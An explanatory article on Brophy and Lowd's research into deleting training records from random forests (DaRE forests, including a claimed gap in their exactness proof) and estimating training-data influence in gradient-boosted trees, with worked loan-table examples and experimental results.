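# Daniel Lowd and Jonathan Brophy on removing and tracing training data in tree ensembles

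## Tree ensembles and the two questions about their training data

Jonathan Brophy and Daniel Lowd, computer scientists at the University of Oregon, studied how individual training examples affect tree ensembles, machine-learning models that combine the predictions of many decision trees. Tree ensembles are a standard tool for tabular data, such as credit histories, patient records and sensor logs, where each row is a case and each column is an attribute.

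Lowd and Brophy study how a company that deletes a person's record on request can also remove it from a tree ensemble it has already trained, and how to identify which training records produced a given prediction. *Machine Unlearning for Random Forests* (Brophy and Lowd, 2021) answers the first question with DaRE (data removal-enabled) forests, a kind of random forest that supports fast deletion. *Adapting and Evaluating Influence-Estimation Methods for Gradient-Boosted Decision Trees* (Brophy, Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2023) takes up the second and compares eight methods. Both questions involve comparing the company's current model with the one it would have had without a particular record.

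### Trees, forests and boosting on one small table

Suppose a lender holds records of eight past loans and wants to predict whether new applicants will repay.

| Applicant | Income (thousands) | Debt payments (% of income) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 21 | 50 | defaulted |
| B | 28 | 45 | defaulted |
| C | 35 | 12 | defaulted |
| D | 24 | 25 | repaid |
| E | 45 | 30 | repaid |
| F | 52 | 18 | repaid |
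| G | 61 | 22 | repaid |
| H | 78 | 35 | repaid |

A decision tree sends each applicant through a series of yes-or-no tests to a leaf, which gives the prediction. The test at each node, called a split, compares an attribute with a threshold. Training starts at the top of the tree (the root), picks the split that best separates the outcomes, and repeats the search inside each resulting group until everyone in a group has the same outcome or the tree reaches a depth limit.

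A common score for choosing the best split is the Gini index. For each of the two groups, it is one minus the sum of the squared shares of each outcome, and the split's score is the average of the two results, weighted by group size. A score of zero means that the split separates the outcomes perfectly. Here, splitting on income at 40,000 gives the lowest score, 0.1875, because all four applicants above that threshold repaid and three of the four below it defaulted. Splitting on debt payments at 40% comes second with 0.208. If the lender stops after the income split, the tree predicts a repayment probability of 100% above the threshold and 25% below it. A new applicant who earns 30,000 and spends 20% of it on debt therefore gets 25%.

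A random forest averages the predictions of many trees, trained independently with some randomness so that they differ. Usually, each tree trains on a random sample of the rows, drawn with replacement, and each split can use only a random subset of the attributes. A tree restricted to debt payments would split the loan table at 40%. This would group the new applicant with six past borrowers, five of whom repaid, so the tree would predict an 83% chance of repayment. A forest of this tree and the earlier one, both trained on all eight rows, would predict 54%.

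Gradient-boosted trees come one after another, each correcting the errors left by those before it. The model starts from an initial estimate $f_0$, typically the average outcome, and at step $t$ adds a new tree $m_t$, scaled by a learning rate $\eta$:

$$f_t(x) = f_{t-1}(x) + \eta\, m_t(x)$$

With squared error, the tree $m_t$ fits the remaining errors. The loan model starts at 0.625 because five of the eight borrowers repaid. With a learning rate of one half, the first tree splits on income and lowers the new applicant's prediction to 0.44. The second tree splits on debt payments and raises it to 0.51. It is harder to isolate one record's effect in boosted trees than in a forest, because a record that changes the first tree also changes the errors that every later tree is fitted to.

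### How trees now compare with neural networks

Splits suit tables because they handle mixed column types, missing entries and attributes on very different scales, as the paper *TabFM* (2026) explains. The paper still describes tree ensembles as the main tool for learning from tables. Boosted trees were also the most accurate tool for about two decades, but they no longer are on the main benchmarks. Their rivals are tabular foundation models, which are neural networks pretrained on huge numbers of tables. These models use the labelled rows of a new table as context to predict the remaining rows, without further training.

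The change was still incomplete in June 2026. *Beyond IID* (2026) introduced the benchmark BeyondArena and compared 11 models on 142 data sets. The foundation models matched or beat the others on tables of up to 100,000 rows. Tuned trees and conventional neural networks kept the lead on larger tables and on grouped ones, where the test rows come from a group absent from the training data, such as a new hospital. Several of the paper's authors work for Prior Labs, a company that builds foundation models of this kind. In September, Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) reported that its model ranked first overall on BeyondArena, though tuned conventional networks stayed ahead on the benchmark's large, grouped and time-ordered tables. On another suite of 300 data sets, the model beat CatBoost, the strongest tree method there, on 91% of train-test splits. By November, Qu, Hudovernik and colleagues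 (2026) were reporting in *NVIDIA Kumo Tabular* that the strongest foundation models were well ahead of tuned and ensembled boosted trees on both BeyondArena and the older benchmark TabArena.

So the reason to study trees is now more their wide use than their accuracy. Deletion also works differently in the newer models. The model of Qu and colleagues learned its weights only from artificial tables and takes the lender's rows as context at prediction time, so the lender can delete a borrower by leaving out the row and rebuilding anything cached from it. Removing a row from a tree ensemble takes more work because the splits and leaves were built from the rows during training.

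### Exact unlearning

If the lender deletes applicant C from its database, the model doesn't change. C's default still helps to set both the threshold of 40,000 and the 25% in the lower leaf. This is a privacy risk because, as Brophy (2022) points out in *Understanding and Adapting Tree Ensembles*, attackers can sometimes infer from a model which records it was trained on. A company may also want to remove records that turn out to be corrupted or planted.

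Brophy and Lowd base their standard for removal on a 2019 definition by Ginart and colleagues. Let $A$ be the training procedure, which turns a data set $D$ into a model. Let $R$ be a removal method, which takes the trained model $A(D)$, the data and the record $z$ to delete, and returns an updated model. The method achieves exact unlearning if

$$P\big(A(D \setminus z)\big) = P\big(R(A(D), D, z)\big)$$

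The removal method must produce each possible model with the same probability as training on the data without $z$ would.

The comparison is between probabilities rather than two models because training a forest involves chance. Two runs on the same table usually give different forests, so no single forest counts as the retrained one. A rule that required a match with one particular run would reject even a forest properly retrained from scratch.

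The definition requires a removal method to produce each possible model with the same probability as retraining would. Suppose the lender uses the loan table to grow one tree with one split, and tosses a fair coin to decide which attribute the split may use. Retraining without C gives an income tree half the time and a debt tree the other half. A removal method that always returns the debt tree fails because the probabilities differ, even though retraining could have produced that tree. A method that keeps the original coin toss and recomputes only the threshold and the leaf values passes, because the toss never depended on C and the two trees remain equally likely. DaRE forests save time through this general kind of reuse. When Brophy and Lowd write that deletion yields "exactly the same model" as retraining, they mean that the probabilities are equal.

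A looser standard, approximate unlearning, allows the two probabilities of any set of models to differ by a factor between $e^{-\varepsilon}$ and $e^{\varepsilon}$; exact unlearning is the case $\varepsilon = 0$. Retraining from scratch trivially meets the exact standard, but it requires a full training run for every deletion request.

### Influence and leave-one-out retraining

The answer to the second question is a number called influence. A training example's influence is how much it raises or lowers the model's loss on a chosen target example, such as the new applicant. The loss comes from a chosen loss function, which measures how far a prediction is from the true outcome. Brophy and colleagues treat influence as positive when the training example lowers the loss and negative when it raises it.

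The most direct way to measure influence is leave-one-out retraining: remove one example, retrain, and compare the losses. For a training example $z_i$ and a target $z_e$ with attributes $x_e$ and true outcome $y_e$,

$$I_{\text{LOO}}(z_i, z_e) = \ell\big(y_e, A(D \setminus z_i)(x_e)\big) - \ell\big(y_e, A(D)(x_e)\big)$$

where $\ell$ is the loss. If training involves chance, one retraining is not enough, and the comparison has to be between average losses over several runs.

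The one-split tree that may use either attribute gives the new applicant a 25% chance of repaying. If the applicant does repay, the squared error is $(1 - 0.25)^2 = 0.5625$. Without C, everyone left with debt payments below 40% repaid and everyone above defaulted, so the debt split gets a perfect score of zero and replaces the income split at the root. The retrained tree predicts 100%, and the loss falls to zero. C's influence is therefore −0.5625, which means that this record made the prediction much worse. If the applicant defaults instead, the same retraining raises the loss from 0.0625 to 1, and C's influence is +0.9375. The sign depends on whether the applicant repays, which a lender who refuses the loan never learns.

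Leave-one-out retraining is easy to understand and works for almost any model, and researchers often treat it as the gold standard. But it takes a lot of computation. One data set in the 2023 study contains credit data on 30,000 people in Taiwan, and scoring all of them this way requires retraining the model 30,000 times.

The method also measures only the effect of removing one record while keeping all the others, so scores for single records don't necessarily add up to the effect of removing a group. If the table had a second record with the same income, debts and outcome as C, the influence of each on the applicant who repays would shrink to about −0.08, because the remaining one would preserve the income split. Deleting both would lower the loss by 0.64.

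### Why gradient methods do not apply directly

For neural networks, researchers already had faster estimates. A network's parameters are continuous, so researchers can use calculus to estimate how they would shift if one training example counted slightly more or less. Influence functions, which Koh and Liang brought from robust statistics to deep learning in 2017, do this for the finished model. TracIn, which Pruthi and colleagues published in 2020, adds up an example's effects during training. Much of the research on deletion also assumed continuous parameters.

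The training loss does not change smoothly with a tree's splits. Moving the income threshold from 40,000 to 41,000 puts no past borrower on a different side, so the loss stays the same, but moving it past 45,000 sends applicant E to a different leaf. The choice of attribute changes even more abruptly. Suppose C's weight in the training data is gradually reduced from 1 to 0. At first the new applicant's prediction rises slowly from 25% to 26%. When the weight reaches about 0.87, the debt split becomes better than the income split and replaces it, and the prediction jumps to 85%. It then climbs to 100% as the weight falls to zero. A derivative taken at full weight reflects only the slow initial rise, so extrapolating from it gives a prediction of 31% without C instead of 100%.

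The gradient in gradient boosting describes how the loss changes with the model's predictions, which determines the errors the next tree is fitted to. It doesn't show how a split would change if a training record were removed. Tracking changes to the splits exactly would mean considering every structure that each tree might take after a removal, and the number of possible structures grows exponentially.

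Leaf values vary smoothly with the weight of a training record, unlike splits. BoostIn, one of the two main methods Brophy and colleagues developed, holds the splits fixed and works with the leaf values. The other, TREX, approximates the ensemble by a weighted sum over similar training examples.

### The authors and the order of the work

The research came out of Lowd's group at Oregon, where Brophy completed a doctoral dissertation under Lowd's supervision in December 2022. The dissertation, subtitled *A Training Data Perspective*, covers deletion, influence, and how to estimate the uncertainty of a boosted regression model's individual predictions. Brophy and Lowd presented their influence work first, with an early version of TREX at a workshop in 2020. A workshop paper on adding and removing data in trees followed in 2021, and the full DaRE paper appeared at the International Conference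 on Machine Learning later that year. Zayd Hammoudeh, a fellow graduate student in the lab, is acknowledged in the DaRE paper for discussions and feedback, and co-authored the influence study, which the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* published in 2023. Hammoudeh and Lowd also wrote a survey of influence estimation. The DaRE paper and the influence study both acknowledge a grant from the Air Force Research Laboratory and DARPA, the US defence department's research agency, and the influence study lists a second DARPA grant.

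## How a DaRE forest deletes a training example

Each tree in a DaRE forest stores the counts behind its splits. When a company deletes a record, the algorithm uses these counts to check whether any split would be different without that record. It retrains only the part of the tree below a split that changes.

### One deletion, step by step

Brophy and Lowd's forests predict yes-or-no outcomes, labelled positive or negative. Each decision node stores how many training examples reach it and how many of those are positive. It also stores both counts for the left branch of every candidate split, meaning each combination of attribute and threshold considered for the node. Subtracting these from the node's totals gives the right-branch counts. Each leaf stores its own counts and a list of the training examples that reach it.

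A deletion starts at the root of each tree:

1. Subtract the example from the node's counts and from the counts of each candidate split.
2. Rescore every candidate using the new counts.
3. If a different candidate now scores best, collect the remaining examples from the leaves below, divide them by the new split and retrain both branches. The work on this tree is then finished.
4. If the same candidate still scores best, follow the branch that the deleted example took and repeat the check at the next node. At a leaf, take the example off the list and recompute the leaf's value.

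Rescoring doesn't require reading the training data again, because the Gini index depends only on counts. Suppose a split divides a node's $N$ examples into a left branch with $N_L$ examples, $s_L$ of them positive, and a right branch with $N_R$ examples, $s_R$ of them positive. The Gini impurity of the left branch is

$$g_L = 1-\left(\frac{s_L}{N_L}\right)^2-\left(\frac{N_L-s_L}{N_L}\right)^2$$

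and the right branch's impurity, $g_R$, has the same form. The split's score is the average of the two, weighted by branch size: $(N_L\,g_L+N_R\,g_R)/N$. Lower scores are better.

Suppose a node has four positive and four negative examples and two candidate splits. Split A sends three positives and one negative to the left, and one positive and three negatives to the right. Each branch has a Gini impurity of $1-(3/4)^2-(1/4)^2=0.375$, so A scores 0.375. Split B sends two positives to the left, and two positives and four negatives to the right. Its left branch is pure, so its impurity is 0. Its right branch has an impurity of 0.444 and holds six of the eight examples, so B scores $(6/8)(0.444)=0.333$. B is the better split because its score is lower.

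| Deleted example | Score of A | Score of B | What happens at the node |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.375 | 0.333 | Training chooses B |
| A positive on A's right and B's left | 0.214 | 0.381 | A replaces B, and both branches are retrained |
| A negative on the right of both | 0.405 | 0.343 | B stays, and only the counts change |

Deleting the positive example leaves only negatives in A's right branch, which makes A the better split. The algorithm must then discard the old branches, because retraining would have divided the data differently. If the deleted example is the negative one, B remains the better split, so the algorithm moves on to B's right branch and checks the next split there.

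### Sampling the candidate thresholds

A numerical attribute can have almost as many possible thresholds as the node has examples, and storing counts for all of them would take too much memory. Brophy and Lowd limit DaRE trees to what they call valid thresholds, which lie between two neighbouring values with opposite outcomes. The best threshold is always one of these. In the loan table, the eight incomes have seven gaps between them, but the only valid thresholds are 22,500, 26,000 and 40,000.

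The algorithm draws $k$ of each attribute's valid thresholds at random and ignores the rest. As in an ordinary random forest, each node also considers only a random subset of the attributes. Brophy and Lowd found that values of $k$ between 5 and 25 were enough to preserve accuracy. On a data set of Olympic results, a low $k$ improved the predictions.

A deletion can make a sampled threshold invalid, such as by removing the only example with the value just below it. To detect this, each node also keeps counts for the values just below and just above every sampled threshold. When a threshold becomes invalid, the algorithm gathers the node's data and draws a replacement from the valid thresholds not yet in the sample.

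### Random nodes and the missing bootstrap

Rebuilding takes the most computation near the top of a tree, where each node holds many examples. DaRE forests can therefore use random nodes in the top layers. A random node splits on a randomly chosen attribute, at a threshold drawn uniformly between that attribute's lowest and highest values at the node, without using the outcomes. It needs rebuilding only if a deletion leaves one of its branches empty. The layers below use greedy nodes, which split on the best-scoring candidate, as described above.

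Deleting an example from a forest of only random nodes would take very little computation, but such a forest predicts poorly. Brophy and Lowd tested fully random trees on the Higgs data set, 11 million particle-physics records in which the task is to recognise Higgs boson production. The trees got 60.8% of the test cases right, compared with 74.4% for a greedy DaRE forest. Using only a few random layers reduces accuracy much less. On a bank's telephone-marketing data, replacing the top ten layers with random ones raised the test error by only about 0.35 percentage points. PyPI's *DaRE RF*, the public page for Brophy and Lowd's Python library, lists the number of thresholds and the number of random layers as settings for the user to choose.

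DaRE forests also train every tree on the full data set, without bootstrapping, the usual practice of training each tree on rows drawn with replacement. Bootstrapping could put several copies of a record in the same tree, and the deletion algorithm would have to keep track of them. Brophy and Lowd saw no reason to add this bookkeeping, since the accuracy of standard forests with and without bootstrapping differed by at most 0.6 percentage points across their 14 data sets.

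### The exactness proof and a gap in it

Brophy and Lowd's main theorem states that deletion from a DaRE forest achieves exact unlearning. Part of the argument is that the updated counts at a node match those that retraining would compute, so the same candidates lead to the same best split. Each node uses only its own share of the data, and the trees are independent, so this result extends to the whole forest.

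The random choice of candidates is the harder part of deletion, but random nodes are easy to update. If a deletion narrows an attribute's range and the old threshold still lies inside it, the algorithm keeps that threshold, which has the same distribution as a fresh uniform draw from the new range. If the threshold lies outside, the algorithm draws a new one.

For greedy nodes, the proof relies on a lemma. It states that after the algorithm replaces any invalid thresholds, every possible set of $k$ thresholds is equally likely, just as it would be under retraining. Suppose an attribute has $n$ valid thresholds and a deletion invalidates one of them. There are two ways to end up with a particular set $S$ of the remaining thresholds. Training may have drawn $S$ at the start. Or it may have drawn one of the $k$ sets that contain the invalidated threshold in place of a member of $S$, after which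 the algorithm happened to pick the missing member from the $n-k$ thresholds available. Together these give

$$\frac{1}{\binom{n}{k}}\left(1+\frac{k}{n-k}\right)=\frac{1}{\binom{n-1}{k}}$$

which is the probability of drawing $S$ when retraining with $n-1$ valid thresholds. If a deletion invalidates several thresholds, the proof treats them one at a time.

The algebra is correct, but it assumes that a deletion can only remove valid thresholds. A deletion can also create one, and the lemma then fails. Suppose four examples at a node have the values 1, 2, 3 and 4 on some attribute, with outcomes positive, positive, negative and positive, and that $k=1$. The valid thresholds are 2.5 and 3.5. Deleting the example at 2 makes 1 and 3 neighbours. They have opposite outcomes, so a new valid threshold at 2.0 replaces the one at 2.5.

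Retraining would pick 2.0 or 3.5 with probability 1/2 each, but the deletion rule makes 3.5 more likely. Half the time, training had already drawn 3.5, which is still valid, so the algorithm keeps it. Otherwise training had drawn 2.5, which the algorithm replaces with 2.0 or 3.5 at equal odds. The node therefore uses 2.0 with probability 1/4 and 3.5 with probability 3/4. The bias towards 3.5 is a trace of the deleted record, which exact unlearning is supposed to rule out.

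A small change to the rule, replacing 2.5 directly with 2.0, would fix the problem here by giving both thresholds probability 1/2. The replacement makes sense because 2.0 separates the remaining examples the same way 2.5 did.

Later publications repeat the result without a correction. Brophy's dissertation reprints the lemma and its proof unchanged, and the proceedings page for Brophy and Lowd's paper shows no erratum. *An Introduction to Machine Unlearning* (2022) cites the theorem as proof of exactness. *Example-based Explanations for Random Forests using Machine Unlearning* (2024), which builds on DaRE, and *A Survey on Machine Unlearning* (2024) also treat DaRE's deletions as exact. The survey describes another tree method designed so that deletions never create new split candidates, which is the condition the lemma requires. The page for version 1.1.4 of the Python library mentions no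 change. The calculation applies to the rule as published, and the code may handle this case differently.

The failure can occur only if the deleted example is the last one at the node with its value on a numerical attribute, the values on either side have opposite outcomes, and the attribute has more than $k$ valid thresholds. With $k$ or fewer, the sample includes them all. Yes-or-no attributes have only one possible threshold, so the failure can't occur on the one data set in the study that has only yes-or-no attributes.

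The conditions are not unusual, though, when attributes are finely measured. Deleting applicant C from the loan table meets them if $k$ is 1 or 2, because C's income of 35,000 lies between those of an applicant who defaulted (28,000) and one who repaid (45,000).

The error is small when there are many valid thresholds, because the one that disappears was probably not in the sample. With 10,000 valid thresholds and $k=10$, retraining would include the new threshold one time in 1,000, while the deletion rule would almost never include it. These probabilities differ by about 0.1 percentage points for one attribute at one node, though such differences could add up over many deletions. The practical effect is probably slight, but the theorem does not fully hold for the published rule.

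### What a deletion costs

If no split changes and every sampled threshold stays valid, deleting one example from one tree takes time

$$O(\tilde p\, k\, d_{\max})$$

where $\tilde p$ is the number of attributes considered at each node and $d_{\max}$ is the maximum depth of the tree. The algorithm rescores $\tilde p k$ candidates at each level on the way down, however large the training set is. In the Higgs forest, with 5 attributes, 10 thresholds and 20 levels, that means at most 1,000 scores in each of the 50 trees. The training set has 8.8 million examples.

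Other deletions take longer. Replacing an invalid threshold at a node with $|D|$ examples adds $O(|D|\log|D|)$ time, because the algorithm must sort the data. Rebuilding the tree below a node at depth $d$ adds $O(\tilde p\,|D|\,(d_{\max}-d))$. In the worst case, the best split changes at the root of every tree, and deletion is no faster than training the forest again. Brophy and Lowd consider this very unlikely, because the trees choose their root splits from different sets of attributes and the gap in score between the best and second-best splits is usually larger than one example can change.

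A simpler approach would store no counts and retrain only the branches that contained the deleted example. This would be at most $d_{\max}$ times faster than full retraining, where $d_{\max}$ was 10 to 20 in the experiments, because choosing the root split again would still require reading all the data.

The algorithm can also process several deletions together, retraining each node at most once. An appendix to the 2021 paper describes how to do this, although Wang, Shen and colleagues (2024) write in *DynFrs* that DaRE cannot delete in batches.

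### Speed, accuracy and memory in the experiments

Brophy and Lowd tested the forests on 13 real data sets and one synthetic one, ranging from 14,635 surgical cases to the 11 million Higgs records. They measured speedup as the number of examples a DaRE forest deletes in the time it takes to retrain once from scratch. They set the number of random layers by adding them until cross-validation performance fell below the greedy forest's by more than a chosen tolerance.

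They chose the examples to delete either uniformly at random or by a method meant to approximate the worst case. In the second method, they drew 1,000 random candidates before each deletion and deleted the one that would force the most retraining. The table gives the geometric mean of the speedups over the 14 data sets, with the range in brackets.

| Forest | Random deletions | Costly deletions |
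|---|---|---|
| No random nodes | 257× (6–12,232) | 52× (5–626) |
| Random nodes, 0.1% tolerance | 366× (10–9,735) | 79× (8–1,106) |
| Random nodes, 0.25% tolerance | 494× (13–17,044) | 102× (8–961) |
| Random nodes, 0.5% tolerance | 681× (68–22,011) | 139× (33–950) |
| Random nodes, 1.0% tolerance | 1,272× (145–35,856) | 263× (47–1,476) |

The speedups vary so much between data sets that the averages are a poor guide to any single one. The sixfold speedup was on credit-card fraud data, where fewer than 0.2% of transactions are fraudulent. When Brophy and Lowd repeated the tests with entropy, another common score for splits, the smallest speedup for random deletions in forests without random nodes was 81× and the average rose to 715×.

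Costly deletions caused extra retraining especially in the deeper layers. Nodes there hold few examples, so removing one can easily change the best split.

The speedup matters most on large data sets. Retraining to delete a single example from the Higgs data set took 1.3 hours. In that time, a DaRE forest with three random layers deleted more than 17,000 examples, at an average of 0.283 seconds each. Its test error was 0.5% higher than the greedy forest's.

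Without random nodes, DaRE forests predicted about as well as the standard random forests in scikit-learn, a widely used Python library, so the speedups in the first row of the table involve essentially no loss of accuracy. The scores were within 0.2 percentage points on nine data sets and within 0.4 on a tenth. On the other four, the DaRE forest was significantly better. The largest gain was on the Olympic data, where its AUC, a measure of how well a model ranks positives above negatives, was 0.871 against 0.819 for the standard forest.

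A DaRE forest without random nodes took up 10 to 113 times as much memory as a scikit-learn forest with the same number of trees and maximum depth. Both approaches need to keep the training data for later deletions, and including that data in both totals lowers the ratio to between 6 and 26. Most of the extra memory usually goes to the counts for candidate splits, so it grows with $k$. The Higgs forest used 44 gigabytes with $k=10$, compared with 1.3 gigabytes for the standard forest, and with $k=25$ it didn't fit in the memory of a 70-gigabyte machine.

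## How influence is estimated in gradient-boosted trees

Faster alternatives to leave-one-out retraining keep the existing model's splits and estimate only how its leaf values would change without a given record. Most of the methods that Brophy and colleagues compared depend on this fixed-structure assumption.

### Holding the splits fixed

Sharchilev, Ustinovsky and colleagues (2018), in *Finding Influential Training Samples for Gradient Boosted Decision Trees*, justified the assumption by noting that leaf values, unlike splits, change smoothly when the data change slightly. Keeping the old splits also avoids searching for new ones, which takes up much of the training time.

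In the boosted loan model, the first tree splits on income and the second on debt payments, and together they give the new applicant a 0.51 chance of repaying. If the lender removes applicant C and recomputes the starting average and the leaf values but keeps both splits, the prediction rises to 0.63. Full retraining raises it to 0.93, because without C both trees split on debt payments. The estimate that assumes a fixed structure gets the direction right but misses nearly three-quarters of the change.

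Sharchilev and colleagues' first method, LeafRefit, does this recomputation exactly. It takes the record out of its leaf in each tree and refits the leaf values from the first tree to the last, because one changed leaf affects every later tree. Without C, the prediction for borrowers in the first tree's low-income leaf is 0.52 instead of 0.44. Applicant D is in that leaf and did repay, so the error the second tree must correct for D shrinks from 0.56 to 0.48. D shares a leaf with the new applicant in the second tree, so the smaller error changes the new applicant's prediction too. In a model with hundreds of trees, these changes spread from leaf to leaf and grow, which Sharchilev and colleagues call a "snowball" effect. Tracking them for all $n$ training records across $T$ trees takes time proportional to $Tn^2$.

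Their second method, LeafInfluence, replaces removal with a derivative: how fast the target's loss changes as a training record's weight changes. For a small enough change in weight the splits really do stay the same. With squared loss, taken here as half the squared error, and all weights equal to one, the value $\theta$ of a leaf holding $n_\ell$ records changes at the rate

$$\frac{\partial \theta}{\partial w_i}=\frac{1}{n_\ell}\left(\mathbf 1[i\in\text{leaf}]\,(r_i-\theta)-\sum_{j\in\text{leaf}}\frac{\partial f_{t-1}(x_j)}{\partial w_i}\right)$$

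where $r_i$ is the error that the earlier trees left on record $i$. The first term is the record's direct pull on its own leaf. The sum is the snowball effect, the changes that earlier trees have already caused in the predictions for everyone in the leaf.

Sharchilev and colleagues tested the methods on the Adult data set of census records. They drew 2,000 training records whose removal changes at least one split and 2,000 whose removal changes none. They then scored each method's ranking against the true one, with 1 meaning a perfect match. LeafRefit scored 1.00 against leave-one-out retraining when the splits stayed the same and 0.10 when they changed. LeafInfluence scored 1.00 in both groups, but it was compared with the derivative, which can differ greatly from the effect of removing the record.

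They also tried a faster "single-point" version of each method, which ignores the snowball effect by treating the trees as independent. Even where the splits stayed the same, its score fell to 0.38 for LeafRefit and 0.39 for LeafInfluence. BoostIn also ignores the snowball effect, yet it did better than the full methods in most of Brophy and colleagues' tests, even though the single-point scores suggested that the effect was too important to leave out.

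### BoostIn

BoostIn adapts TracIn, a method for neural networks. A network learns in many small steps, each based on a few training examples. At every step that used a given example, TracIn multiplies the gradient of the target's loss by the gradient of the example's loss, scales the product by the learning rate, and adds it to a running total. If the two gradients point the same way, a step that lowers the example's loss also lowers the target's. *A Snapshot of Influence* (2025) describes TracIn as simple, relatively efficient and still widely used.

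In boosting, each new tree is a training step. A training example affects the target directly only in trees where the two share a leaf. For each such tree, BoostIn multiplies the gradient of the target's loss by the estimated change in the leaf value, then sums over trees:

$$I_{\text{BoostIn}}(z_i,z_e)=-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbf 1[\text{same leaf in tree } t]\;\frac{\partial \ell\big(y_e,f_t(x_e)\big)}{\partial f_t(x_e)}\;\eta\,\frac{\partial\theta_t}{\partial w_i}$$

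$$\frac{\partial\theta_t}{\partial w_i}=-\frac{g_i+h_i\,\theta_t}{\sum_{j\in\text{leaf}}h_j+\lambda}$$

Here $\theta_t$ is the value of the shared leaf before the learning rate $\eta$ scales it, and $g_i$ and $h_i$ are the first and second derivatives of the loss on the training example just before tree $t$ is added. The regularization constant $\lambda$ shrinks leaf values towards zero. The minus sign makes influence positive when the example lowers the target's loss.

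Suppose three training examples reach a leaf with residuals (remaining errors) of 2, 1 and 0. With squared loss and no regularization, the leaf value is their average, 1. At a learning rate of 0.1, the tree raises the target's prediction by 0.1, which cuts the target's residual from 1.5 to 1.4, so the gradient of the target's loss is −1.4. For the first example, the leaf's contribution changes at a rate of $0.1\times(2-1)/3=0.033$, so its influence is $1.4\times0.033$, or about 0.047.

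| Residual of the training example | BoostIn influence | Exact change in the target's loss if the leaf is refitted without it |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | +0.047 | +0.071 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | −0.047 | −0.069 |

The example with a residual of 2 raises the leaf's value, as the target requires, and the example with a residual of 0 lowers it. The middle example's residual equals the average, so removing it changes nothing. BoostIn's values are about a third too small here because the derivative describes the effect of a slight change in weight, and removing one of three examples is a large change. The gap shrinks as leaves contain more examples, and the ranking is the same either way.

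BoostIn's formula is close to the single-point version of LeafInfluence. The difference is that LeafInfluence computes the target's gradient once, from the finished model, while BoostIn recomputes it after every tree. When the target's error shrinks during training, BoostIn therefore gives more weight to the early trees, where the error was still large.

### TREX and TreeSim

TREX takes a different route, based on representer-point methods for neural networks. It trains a second, simpler model to approximate the boosted trees and explains that model instead. The second model measures the similarity $K(x_i,x_e)$ of two examples by the leaves they share across the ensemble, and its prediction is a weighted sum over the training set:

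$$\hat f(x_e)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\alpha_i\,K(x_i,x_e)$$

The weights $\alpha_i$ come from training and are larger for examples that the second model fits poorly. Each term of the sum is one training example's contribution to the prediction, and it counts as positive influence if it moves the prediction towards the target's true outcome. The decomposition is exact for the second model, but its usefulness depends on how closely that model approximates the trees.

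TreeSim drops the second model and uses only the similarity. It gives the similarity a plus sign if the training example and the target have the same outcome and a minus sign if they don't. In the two-tree loan model, C and D share both leaves with the new applicant. A and B share only the low-income leaf, and E to H share only the leaf for low debt payments. If similarity is the number of shared leaves and the applicant repays, D scores +2, C scores −2, A and B score −1 each, and E to H score +1 each.

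BoostIn also scores D highest, at +0.070, and C lowest, at −0.041. But it gives E to H only +0.002 each, because their residuals are close to the average of the leaf they share with the applicant. TreeSim doesn't use residuals, so it rates these four borrowers half as important as D.

### The five tests

Measuring the true influence of a set of training examples requires retraining, so Brophy and colleagues judged each method by what happened when they acted on its ranking. They used 22 real data sets and four boosting libraries: LightGBM, XGBoost, CatBoost and scikit-learn. The eight methods were BoostIn, TREX, TreeSim, LeafRefit, LeafInfluence, the single-point version of LeafInfluence, leave-one-out retraining, and a sampling method that trains many models on random subsets of the data and compares those trained with an example to those trained without it.

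In two of the tests, Brophy and colleagues removed the highest-ranked training examples, up to 2% of the training set, and retrained the model. They measured how much the loss rose on a single target in one test and on a group of targets in the other. In two more tests, they changed the labels of highly ranked examples instead of removing them, again for one target and for a group. In the fifth, they flipped some training labels and checked how well each method identified the affected examples as harmful.

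BoostIn did best overall at finding examples to remove, but LeafRefit, TREX and TreeSim did better at targeted label edits, which aim to change one prediction by relabelling a few training examples. The formulas suggest this is because BoostIn estimates the effect of an example's presence. That effect is zero for the middle example in the leaf above, yet raising the example's outcome by 3 would raise the leaf value by 1. For a label edit, whether two examples share leaves matters more than how well the model currently fits them, and TREX and TreeSim measure shared leaves.

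BoostIn was good at finding flipped labels, but ranking the training examples by their own loss did nearly as well. A wrong label usually disagrees with the model's prediction, so it can be found without estimating influence. Sharchilev and colleagues had reported a similar result in 2018 on three data sets with thousands of flipped labels. A simple detector that looked for disagreement between labels and predictions did best, with their influence methods close behind. Influence scores are more useful for finding the examples that hurt a particular prediction, which training loss can't identify.

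The methods also differ enormously in speed. On the Bean data set, where the task is to tell varieties of dried beans apart by shape, the run times were:

| Method | Run time (seconds) |
|---|---|
| BoostIn | about 1 |
| Leave-one-out retraining | 4,194 |
| LeafInfluence | 70,618 |

LeafInfluence needed almost 20 hours, about 17 times as long as the retraining it was meant to replace. LeafInfluence and LeafRefit were so slow that Brophy and colleagues could run them on only 13 of the 22 data sets, so the results provide little evidence of how either would perform on the larger ones. The computation BoostIn needs for one target grows only in proportion to the number of trees times the number of training examples.

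### Why leave-one-out chooses sets badly

Leave-one-out retraining accounts for changes in the trees' splits, which BoostIn ignores. Brophy and colleagues found that it consistently identified the single most influential training example. This is nearly true by definition, because leave-one-out scores each example by the effect of removing it alone. But it did poorly when they removed its top-ranked examples as a set.

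Each score assumes that every other example stays in the training data. If removing either of two records would change the same split, both get high scores, but removing the second after the first may have no further effect. Such records can fill the top of the ranking. Removing one record can also make another more influential. In the one-split tree with two identical copies of applicant C, removing one copy changes the other's influence from about −0.08 to −0.56.

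Brophy and colleagues tested this explanation by recomputing the leave-one-out ranking after each removal. The method then chose better sets, which suggests that the problem was the outdated ranking, not the individual scores. However, re-ranking is not a general solution, because it multiplies the running time of an already slow method. It would also still miss the two copies of C at first, since neither seems important while the other is present.

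Researchers have found the same difficulty with other kinds of model. *Integrated Influence* (2025) argues that methods based on leaving out one example miss the joint effect of groups of similar examples. Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek (2026), in *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution*, score whole subsets by how much more uncertain a prediction becomes without them, which favours varied sets over redundant ones.

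The leave-one-out result raises the question of whether the tests favour methods that ignore structural change. Retraining can change the splits, so BoostIn has to do well despite those changes. But the removal tests take out many examples at once, several hundred on a data set the size of the Taiwanese credit records, and they use one ranking for all of them. This suits methods whose scores for individual examples can be added to roughly estimate the effect of removing them together. A leave-one-out score that comes from a change in a single split may mean little after the first few removals, while an example that shares many leaves with the target is likely to stay influential.

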